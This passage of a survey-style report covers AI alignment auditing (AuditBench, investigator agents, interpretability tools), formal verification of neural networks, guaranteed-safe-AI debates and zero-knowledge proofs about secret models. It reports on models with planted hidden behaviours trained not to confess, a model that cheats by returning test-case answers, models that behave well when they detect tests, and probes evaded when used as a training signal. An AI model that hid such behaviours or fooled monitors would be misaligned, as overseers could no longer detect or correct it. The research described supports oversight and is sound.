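Human teams cannot play the same game again once they know the answer, so researchers began giving the task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigator that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the reward-model game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Another agent in the paper held hundreds of probing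 conversations without looking for one specific behaviour, and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 language models for comparing auditing tools. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to identify the planted behaviour and could submit ten guesses. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

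| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model's answer must follow | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

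The three best tools use a second AI model to generate varied inputs and do not read the tested model's internal activity. The investigator rarely generated varied inputs well by itself. In two thirds of its attempts with the plain version of the text-continuation tool, it never used the tool.

Access to a model's internals did help with some models. On those taught with documents and given the weaker training against confession, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For one model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts using chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but two of the tools that generate inputs raised the number to 15. On models with the stronger training against confession, the interpretability tools made the investigator slightly worse on average.

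Some investigations failed even though the tool had found useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the format of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking an idea against evidence is easier than coming up with the right idea. A more capable investigator might do better, so their success rates aren't an upper limit for automated audits.

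In the newer tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, investigators with natural language autoencoders found the cause of the reward-model behaviour without seeing training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement. A typical successful investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, translated the model's internal activity during the answer into text, and found references there to known biases in reward models. The tools mainly helped investigators connect individual biases to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of biases they found.

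The two sets of results are compatible because *AuditBench* did not include natural language autoencoders and most of its behaviours have no hidden cause of this kind. The newer tests also used a different investigator and setup from Bricken's, so the improvement over the 2025 rates does not come from the tool alone.

All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a planted behaviour, so it can't show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in a small blind test. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and two benign models are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

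### How much developers should rely on these tools

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work. He thought such systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready. He hoped for something like a medical scan for AI models, and set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He cited the auditing game as an early sign of progress because some of the successful teams had made good use of interpretability tools.

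Amodei wanted other companies to invest more in this research, and governments to require developers to disclose their safety practices. He also supported controls on chip exports, partly to give interpretability time to catch up. His argument covers future dangers as well as ordinary uses such as mortgage lending, where the law may require explanations that current language models cannot provide.

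In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubted that interpretability alone could ever give high confidence that a very capable model was not deceiving people. Sparse autoencoders leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and researchers cannot tell whether that part matters. A tool may also work on today's models and fail on more capable ones. Nanda thought testing models from the outside had serious weaknesses too, and recommended using both methods as layers of protection, since they might fail in different ways.

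Nanda still wanted more interpretability research, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass outside tests, but its internals might show signs that it was doing this. By the end of the year, his team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and toward specific safety problems on which it could measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

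Anthropic's team has since made a similar move. Lindsey's update of December 2026 reports that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, such as monitoring what models leave out of their written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on it in production. Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

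Lindsey's reasons for the change support Amodei's view that the need is urgent. If models write down less of their reasoning, people who monitor them need another source of evidence. The current tools, though, fit Nanda's forecast better than Amodei's goal for 2027. A monitor that catches some misbehaviour is well worth having, but a developer can't conclude that a model is safe just because the monitor raises no alarm.

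### Why absence is harder to establish

An auditor who suspects a hidden trait can establish it with one well-documented case. She can provoke the behaviour several times, find the internal activity that goes with it, and show that changing that activity stops the behaviour. Other people can repeat each step. Even a tool that often gives false leads is useful, because she can discard the leads that fail these tests.

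To show that a model has no hidden trait, an auditor would have to rule out every form the trait might take. In the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, explanations of activity just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, but explanations from two thirds of the way through did not. An auditor who read only the later layer would have found individual biases and no sign of the objective behind them. In the planted game, the researchers could learn which layer to read because they knew what they were looking for, an advantage nobody has with a real model.

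A clean audit should still reduce suspicion, by an amount that depends on how often the method finds real faults. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden trait, and her method would wrongly accuse 5% of harmless models. If it finds 58% of real traits, as the best tool did on *AuditBench*, the chance that a model with a clean result has one is

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 4.7%.

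For the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%. At that rate, a clean result lowers her suspicion from 10% to 8.3%, which hardly justifies the audit. Both rates come from planted traits. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that traits planted by narrow extra training may leave clearer traces than traits that develop during ordinary training, so the success rates for the latter could be lower.

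Developers can make a detector less reliable by using it as a training signal. If they penalise a model whenever a probe detects bad behaviour, training may remove the behaviour, or it may move the information to where the probe cannot detect it. The probe stops firing in both cases, so it cannot show which one happened. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for audits.

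The same imbalance applies to the lender's claim 3, at least if it covers neighbourhoods that the model infers from letters. An auditor could refute the claim by changing the internal signal for neighbourhood and seeing a refusal become an approval, then confirming the effect with two real letters. If she found no such signal, the lender could fairly report that a competent search had found none. But to say that no letter could ever produce the effect, the lender would need an argument that covers every possible input. So far, researchers have built such arguments from an understanding of a network's mechanisms only for very small models.

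## Mathematical proofs about what a model will do

Formal verification can prove that a network satisfies a property for every input in a given range. A program called a *verifier* takes the network, a precise statement of the property and the range of inputs, then tries to construct the proof. It may succeed, find a *counterexample* (an input in the range that breaks the property), or run out of time.

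A verifier has to be *sound*, meaning that whatever it proves is true. Fast methods stay sound by being conservative, so they often fail to prove properties that hold.

### Interval bounds for one applicant

Many neural networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and replace any negative result with zero, which mathematicians write as max(0, z). Suppose the lender's network has a single unit of this kind:

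score = max(0, income − 0.2p).

Here p is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the postcode, and the lender approves scores above 0.3. An auditor wants to prove claim 3 (that changing the postcode alone never changes a decision) for an applicant whose income is 0.6 on the network's scale. *Interval bounds* track the lowest and highest values that each step of the calculation could produce.

1. Since p lies between 0 and 1, 0.2p lies between 0 and 0.2.
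2. So 0.6 − 0.2p lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. Both limits are positive, so replacing negative numbers with zero changes nothing.

The score therefore stays between 0.4 and 0.6, and the lender would approve this applicant at any postcode. The proof covers infinitely many values of p and doesn't require running the network.

It doesn't cover anyone else. For an applicant with an income of 0.4, the score falls from 0.4 at p = 0 to 0.2 at p = 1, so her postcode can decide the outcome, which makes claim 3 false for the model as a whole. The claim is still true for applicants with incomes above 0.5, whom the lender always approves, and for those with incomes of 0.3 or less, whom it always refuses.

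### Why bounds can be too loose

Suppose the lender adds a second unit and lowers its threshold to 0.2:

score = max(0, income − 0.2p) − max(0, 0.3 − 0.2p).

For an income of 0.6, the first unit still gives between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second gives between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest score the bounds allow is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the highest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The threshold lies between them, so the bounds don't prove which side of it the score falls on. The true score is (0.6 − 0.2p) − (0.3 − 0.2p), which is 0.3 at every postcode. The lower bound is too low because it combines the first unit's value at p = 1 with the second's at p = 0, and an application has only one postcode.

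A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the range of p and treating each piece separately.

| Pieces | Bounds on the score in every piece |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.35 |

Two pieces are not quite enough, because the lender approves only scores above 0.2, but four are. The number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of inputs. If ten inputs each needed four pieces, the verifier would have to check 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million.

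The verifier can also carry formulas through the network instead of pairs of numbers. In the example, both units stay positive, so the two postcode terms cancel and the verifier gets exactly 0.3. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method of this kind, CROWN, and adapts it to networks with secret weights. When a unit's input z could be negative or positive, CROWN encloses max(0, z) between two straight lines. If z runs from −1 to 1, the lines could be 0 below and (z + 1)/2 above. At z = 0 the true value is 0, but the upper line allows 0.5, and such errors can grow from layer to layer.

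The verifier can remove the error by treating negative and positive z as separate cases. Each unit split this way doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The leading verifiers use *branch and bound*, in which they calculate bounds, discard every case that the bounds settle, and split only the rest. This usually avoids most of the work, but there is no guarantee that it will for a given network.

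### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools that attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. The rules limit the total time for each group of problems to six hours.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove | Time limit per problem |
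|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence get the same label | 20 seconds |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change | 20 minutes on average |

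The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in the other 1,182. Participants vote on which problems enter the main track, so this rate is weak evidence about networks in general. A deliberately minimal tool settled 1,551 problems, so some were also easy. But the field is widening. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 groups of problems in the main track, and a year later there were 24.

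The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because the range of inputs matters too. Most of the image problems concern *local robustness*, which means that every input within a small distance ε of one particular image gets the same label:

if ‖x − x₀‖ < ε, then label(x) = label(x₀).

A proof for one photograph doesn't apply to another, just as the proof for an income of 0.6 didn't apply to 0.4. To prove claim 3 for all applicants, a verifier has to compare two runs of the same network on applications that differ only in postcode. The competition's original language for stating properties could not express such comparisons, but the language that replaced it in 2026 can, and some of the new problems used it.

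Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but some difficulty remains. For one group of problems, Kaulen started from 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained this way, and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each. The verifier failed to settle 5% of them overall and 14% for the worst network. Robustness was limited even where the verifier finished. One network labelled 57% of ordinary test images correctly, but the verifier could prove that the label would stay correct after small changes to the image for only 35%.

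Verifiers can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or incomplete answer from the winner, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from a tool whose developer blamed a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Since nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems, some mistakes may have gone unnoticed. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs, so a separate program can check them.

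Rounding can also make a proof fail to hold for the deployed model. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step, and different software may round differently. A score whose exact value is just above the lender's threshold could therefore come out just below it. An auditor can allow for this by requiring the proof to include a margin larger than any plausible rounding error.

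### Proofs about language models

Language models are far larger than the networks in the competition, and they choose their words partly at random. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) says that existing formal methods do not readily apply to them, and instead calculates a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Suppose a verifier has examined answers with a total probability of 92%, and the harmful ones among them have a total probability of 2%. The probability of a harmful answer is then between 2% and 10%, because the unexamined 8% could be entirely harmless or entirely harmful.

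*BEAVER* (2025) searches for the most likely sequences first and checks every one whose probability is above a chosen tolerance. Many answers below that tolerance can still add up to a considerable risk. A bound for one prompt also doesn't apply to a slightly different one.

A developer can instead verify a smaller part of the system. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives guarantees for classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content, but the proofs cover only the final part of each classifier. If an earlier part represents a dangerous request as harmless, the request gets through even though the proof still holds. The proofs for the filters in the competition also leave out an earlier step, in which a separate language model turns each sentence into the 30 numbers that the verified network takes as input.

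### How understanding a model can shorten a proof

General-purpose verifiers use little knowledge of how a particular network solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether such knowledge would make proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer and one *attention head*, the component that sets how much the model draws on each number. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

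The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound b on accuracy:

average of f(correct answer, model's answer) ≥ b,

where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the model, but the number of inputs multiplies by 64 with every number added to the list.

Inspection showed that the models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number they attend to most. Gross and colleagues first used this structure to prove that if such a model is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full list. They then used it to replace parts of the model with simple approximations. For example, the attention scores mostly follow one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next.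 The shorter proofs keep that pattern and assume that the rest takes the values most harmful to accuracy.

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the approximations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic improvement | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking only the simpler lists reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points, to 95.3%. That is an impressive result for accuracy, but it would not be enough for a claim like the lender's claim 3, which allows no exceptions, because the model could still be wrong on almost 800,000 inputs.

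The researchers also used the proofs to measure understanding, by counting how many values someone would still have to look up in the model to predict its behaviour, assuming the explanation is right. The count was about a billion for the proof that runs every input and about 16,000 for the one that checks simpler lists. The tightness of the bound indicates whether an explanation is faithful. Among proofs that treated attention as one pattern, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention was closer to one pattern.

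An explanation that yields a short, tight proof has therefore passed a test that doesn't depend on how plausible it sounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this reason, to judge both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. A loose bound is harder to interpret, because it may result from a clumsy proof rather than a wrong explanation. For example, the algebraic improvement in the table doubled the bound with about the same amount of calculation.

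The main obstacle is the part of a model that nobody can explain. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, their total effect will typically be about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them shifting the score the same way, for a total of 1.0. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why such errors cancel. Researchers could estimate the typical error instead, but that would not be a proof.

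A later paper, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), extends the method to another kind of component. It studies networks that do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Earlier researchers had worked out the general algorithm but had not explained how one set of layers carried out its part. The paper explains those layers and supports the explanation with a formal proof. The task is still small and has a known right answer, which makes it much easier than predicting who will repay a loan.

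### Choosing what to prove

A proof covers only the property as written. Suppose the lender removes the postcode from its network's inputs and adds the branch where the customer applied. Changing the postcode alone can no longer affect any decision, so claim 3 is true for every applicant and trivial to prove. But most people apply at a nearby branch, so the network can still use the branch to mark down applicants from the same neighbourhoods.

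The auditor might ask for proof of a stronger property, that no decision would change if the applicant lived elsewhere and everything that depends on her address changed too. To state this formally, someone has to specify how her branch, rent and journey to work depend on where she lives, and the proof would be only as reliable as that specification.

Other aims are even harder to express mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself "believes" is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. An easily measured substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may work until a system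 optimises against it and finds harmful answers that the list doesn't cover.

A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can define a collision between a car and a person, for example, even though nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like. The choice of what to check also matters for AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights one in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the task being completed safely.

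Language models can help write formal specifications, but the same survey finds that their translations from ordinary language usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslation gives false assurance. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that verification tools check whether a program meets its specification but can do little to show whether the specification captures what people meant. For claim 3, a person who knows how the lender takes applications would have to notice the branch.

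### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of the most dangerous AI systems to provide quantitative guarantees of safety. In their proposal, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

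They argue that testing cannot give enough confidence, because a system may behave differently during testing and an attacker may find inputs that the testers missed. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, they note, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped engineers reduce failures to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their case for theory, though engineers also tested materials and learned from collapses.

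In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replied that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal methods to show that software bugs would not cause the Perseverance rover to fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely on Mars, as it did in 2021. Dickson doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats in enough detail for a proof. To prove that a new virus is harmless, researchers might have to simulate a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

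Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, made a similar objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong, although he wants formal verification to remain one method among several.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show how to account for the model's errors in the guarantee. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a proof based on it should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. It rises to 99.9%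 if ε is one in a million, but somebody has to justify that value of ε with evidence from outside the proof.

Dickson also claimed that the proposal's supporters believe in guaranteed failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe objected that the proposal allows specifications with a small, stated probability of harm. That objection is correct, but even a small probability has to come from a model of what the system might do to people. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's supporters, asked how anyone could model human psychology broadly enough to be sure of covering every way people might react.

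The proposal is more convincing for narrower tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI translation of computer programs with proof that the new program behaves like the old one. A synthesiser that checks orders against a list doesn't need a simulated body, but it wouldn't stop a new pathogen missing from the list. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design and suggests turning some of what AI systems learn into verified code. According to the paper, this will probably work for only part of their knowledge. For example, a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognises her mother the way she does.

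Dalrymple put the idea into practice as director of a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The agency had planned to fund specialised AI systems that would use its verification tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI systems improved so quickly that the agency dropped this part of the programme and put more effort into the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes open-source software that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce formally verified work. Dalrymple has since become an adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives cybersecurity as the main application.

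Dickson doubted that advances in AI would help formal verification in time. He now looks too pessimistic about the effort needed to build tools, since a coding agent helped two people build the second-best verifier in the 2026 competition. His objection about modelling the world still holds. ARIA says its vision has not changed, but its new focus avoids much of that difficulty, because specifying what a program should do is far easier than specifying what a virus will do to a human body.

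## Proving a claim about a secret model

A verifier has to read a neural network's weights to prove anything about it, but a lender that treats its weights as a trade secret may refuse to hand them over. The lender can still use cryptography to prove some claims about its model to an auditor who never sees the weights. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand how the model reaches its decisions.

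### One rule for everyone

Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed this approach for automated decisions by companies and governments. They wanted *procedural regularity*, meaning that each person can know that the decision-maker applied the same procedure to her as to everyone else and did not design it to disadvantage her in particular. They drew the idea from American due process, which requires general rules.

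Publishing the source code doesn't achieve this, because the code alone doesn't show that the lender ran it for a particular decision. Ordinary logs don't either, since whoever controls the computer can rewrite them. Kroll and colleagues also wanted a method that would work when the code has to stay secret.

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) describes the wider legal problem that people often have to disclose more than they want to in order to prove a point. Borrowers face this problem as well as lenders, because they have to reveal personal information to show that they qualify for a loan. European law deals with a company's trade secrets by letting an authority or court see them, but a cryptographic proof doesn't require showing them to anyone.

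### Sealing the model in advance

The lender first makes a *commitment*, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. A simple version is

commitment = H(w, r).

Here w stands for the weights, r is a long random number that the lender keeps secret, and H is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. The lender publishes the string. A good commitment is *binding*, so the lender cannot find different weights that fit the same string, and *hiding*, so nobody can learn anything about the weights from it. The random number matters most when the contents are easy to guess. If the lender committed to a decision without r, anyone could hash "approved" and "refused" and see which one matched.

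Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments in a newspaper or an official gazette, which establishes the date. A single public string also prevents the lender from showing the auditor one commitment and its customers another. If a dispute reaches court, the judge can order the lender to hand over w and r, then check whether they produce the published string.

Commitments already help with claim 4, that the auditor examined the same model that decided this application. If the lender publishes a commitment to each score on the day of the decision, it cannot change the score before an auditor reruns the application. However, the lender might have committed to a meaningless file, or might claim to have lost the random number. A court could then assume the worst, but it would not learn which model the lender had used.

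Random choices also make abuse possible. A lender that used a language model, for example, could rerun an application until it got the answer it wanted. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues would calculate all the random choices from one starting number, called a seed. The seed combines a number the lender committed to in advance with one that the applicant writes on her form. Neither side can control the seed, and anyone who has it and the model can repeat the decision exactly.

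### A proof of claims 2 and 4

With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender can show that the sealed model has some property without opening the envelope. The lender could use the following procedure to prove claim 2 (that approval rates for men and women differ by at most three percentage points) and claim 4.

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. The auditor chooses a set of test applications from men and women.
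3. The lender runs its model on them and calculates the gap, |share of men approved − share of women approved|.
4. The lender sends the auditor a proof that the committed weights give a gap of at most 0.03 on these applications.
5. For each later decision, the lender commits to the application and the outcome, and proves that the committed weights produce that outcome from that application.

The lender has to commit to a model before it sees the test applications, or it could train one just to pass on those. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which car software behaved differently during emissions tests. A committed model could still do this if it contained a rule for recognising artificial applications, so the auditor should use realistic ones.

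The proof in step 5 gives the applicant stronger evidence than the statistical tests for swapped models, because it ties her own decision to the published commitment.

Cryptographers require three properties of such a proof. *Completeness* protects an honest lender, who can always produce a proof that the auditor will accept if the gap is 2.5 points. *Soundness* protects the auditor, because a lender whose gap is 3.5 points, or who used other weights, has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. *Zero knowledge* protects the lender's secret, because the auditor learns that the gap is at most three points and nothing more about the weights, not even whether the gap is 0.5 points or 2.9.

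### How the lender turns a calculation into a proof

Proof systems work with equations that contain only additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so the lender has to translate its model into that form. Division, for example, needs a detour. To prove that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, the lender shows that

2a + c = 2cb + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c.

If a is 17 and c is 5, the correct answer is 3, and the equation is 39 = 30 + 9, which is valid because 9 is less than 10. A claim of 4 would require r to be −1, and a claim of 2 would require 19, so neither would pass. This method comes from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024). When the researchers always rounded down instead, which is simpler to prove, their image classifiers lost up to 11.3 percentage points of accuracy. For steps such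 as max(0, z), the lender can instead prove that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

A model produces millions of these equations, and checking them one by one would take too long and reveal the weights. The lender encodes them as polynomials and commits to those. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the auditor picks one of p possible points at random, a false polynomial passes with probability at most d/p. For a degree of one million and a typical p of about 10⁷⁶, this limit is one in 10⁷⁰. The lender also adds random masking so that the values at the chosen point reveal nothing about the weights.

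The auditor doesn't have to be present. The lender can derive the "random" point from a hash of everything it has already committed to, and it can't usefully predict or steer that hash. Anyone, including a debt adviser acting for the applicant, can check the finished proof later.

### Early systems for neural networks

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit, which covers training as well as decisions. The developer commits to its training data and weights, then proves, step by step, that training on those data produced those weights. An outsider can then ask a question about either, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof. One trial audit checked whether any of about a thousand training pictures resembled a copyright holder's work, and cost $108. Their most elaborate audit trained a small film recommender twice, under different conditions, and cost $8,456.

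The ZkAudit paper notes that a financial audit of a large American company costs $13 million on average. The comparison somewhat favors ZkAudit, since a financial audit covers an entire company and the ZkAudit audit covered one small model. The proof also can't show that the training data were genuine. If someone tampered with the data before the developer committed to them, the proof would still be valid.

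Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, designed a certificate for a single bank customer. It states the largest ε for which they can prove that

if distance(x, x*) ≤ ε, then decision(x) = decision(x*).

Here x* is the customer's application, and the distance ignores sensitive features such as sex. The certificate shows that changing her sex would not change the decision, even together with small changes to her other answers. If the lender treated the postcode as a sensitive feature, the same method could prove claim 3 (that changing the postcode alone never changes a decision), but only for this applicant. The method repeats its search for every value of the sensitive feature, which is manageable for two sexes but much less so for thousands of postcodes.

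FairProof worked only on tiny networks, with no more than ten units in their hidden layers. A certificate for a loan applicant took 1.17 minutes on average. Larger networks divide the possible applications into so many regions that the method becomes impractical.

### From test data to real applicants

Claim 2 is about the lender's own applicants, and a proof on test data may not hold for them. A lender that chooses the test data can also pick cases on which its model looks fair. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) addressed both problems by having the auditor check real decisions after the lender has made them.

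In their system, the lender first proves that its model is fair on a private set of past cases. When it then answers applicants, each applicant gives the auditor a commitment to her application so that the lender cannot alter it later, which adds about 0.23 seconds. Afterwards, the lender proves that the gap among these real applications is within the limit, and that a random sample of the decisions came from the committed model. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, this later audit took 9.7 seconds per decision.

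The sample can be small even if the lender has millions of customers. If the lender secretly used another model for 1% of its decisions, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Someone whose application is not in the sample has no proof about her own decision, though the lender could produce one on request. The protocol is also interactive, so it convinces only the auditor who takes part, and everyone else has to trust the auditor.

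Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, avoided running the model on individual cases at all. They calculate a limit on the gap from the weights and from population statistics, such as those a census bureau publishes. For a model that only adds up weighted answers, the gap in average scores is

|Σ wᵢ × δᵢ|,

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and δᵢ is the difference between men's and women's averages for it. If the only difference is 0.04 in credit history, and its weight is 0.5, the average scores differ by 0.02. Neural networks need a more cautious formula, which also uses how far people in each group can be from their group's average. The system took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a network with 47 million parameters.

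The result holds for any applicants who fit the statistics, not just those in one test dataset. It suits claim 2 less well, because the formula limits the gap in the network's average output, not the gap in approval rates. If every man scored 0.51, every woman scored 0.49 and the lender approved scores above 0.5, the average scores would differ by only 0.02, but the lender would approve all the men and none of the women.

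### Larger networks and language models

The methods that bound a network's output over a range of inputs can also work on a secret network. Zhong and colleagues built a system called PANDA, which proves that small changes to an input would not change the network's answer. To save time, the model's owner searches for suitable bounds outside the proof, then proves only that those bounds are valid. For curved functions, the owner can show that a straight line stays on the correct side of the curve over a whole interval by checking four points.

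PANDA handled networks with 2.9 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as earlier systems of its kind, but proving a result still took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as calculating it. The experiments left out the final masking that makes a proof zero-knowledge. Zhong and colleagues expect the masking to increase the time by only a small factor.

Language models are much larger, and proving how a developer trained one is out of reach for now. A 2024 system called Kaizen needed almost 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, and training a language model takes many thousands of steps. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, leave the training out and prove a result instead. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them, as measured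 by

loss = −Σ log p(next word piece | the text so far).

A lower loss means better predictions. Earlier research found that extra training on biomedical papers lowered a model's loss on such papers from 1.32 to 0.99. If a developer claimed to have trained its model for medicine, an auditor could choose medical texts and ask for proof that the model's loss on them is below an agreed limit. The proof would show that the model predicts medical text well, but not what data the developer used or whether it had permission to use them.

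The table compares what these systems can prove and how long it takes.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (2024) | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | One training step on one image | 48 to 328 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 9 kB |
| FairProof (2024) | Credit model, about 100 parameters | Fairness for one applicant | 70 seconds | Seconds | 44 kB |
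| PANDA (2026) | Image classifier, 2.9 million parameters | One image and small changes to it | 226 seconds | 10 seconds | 17 MB |
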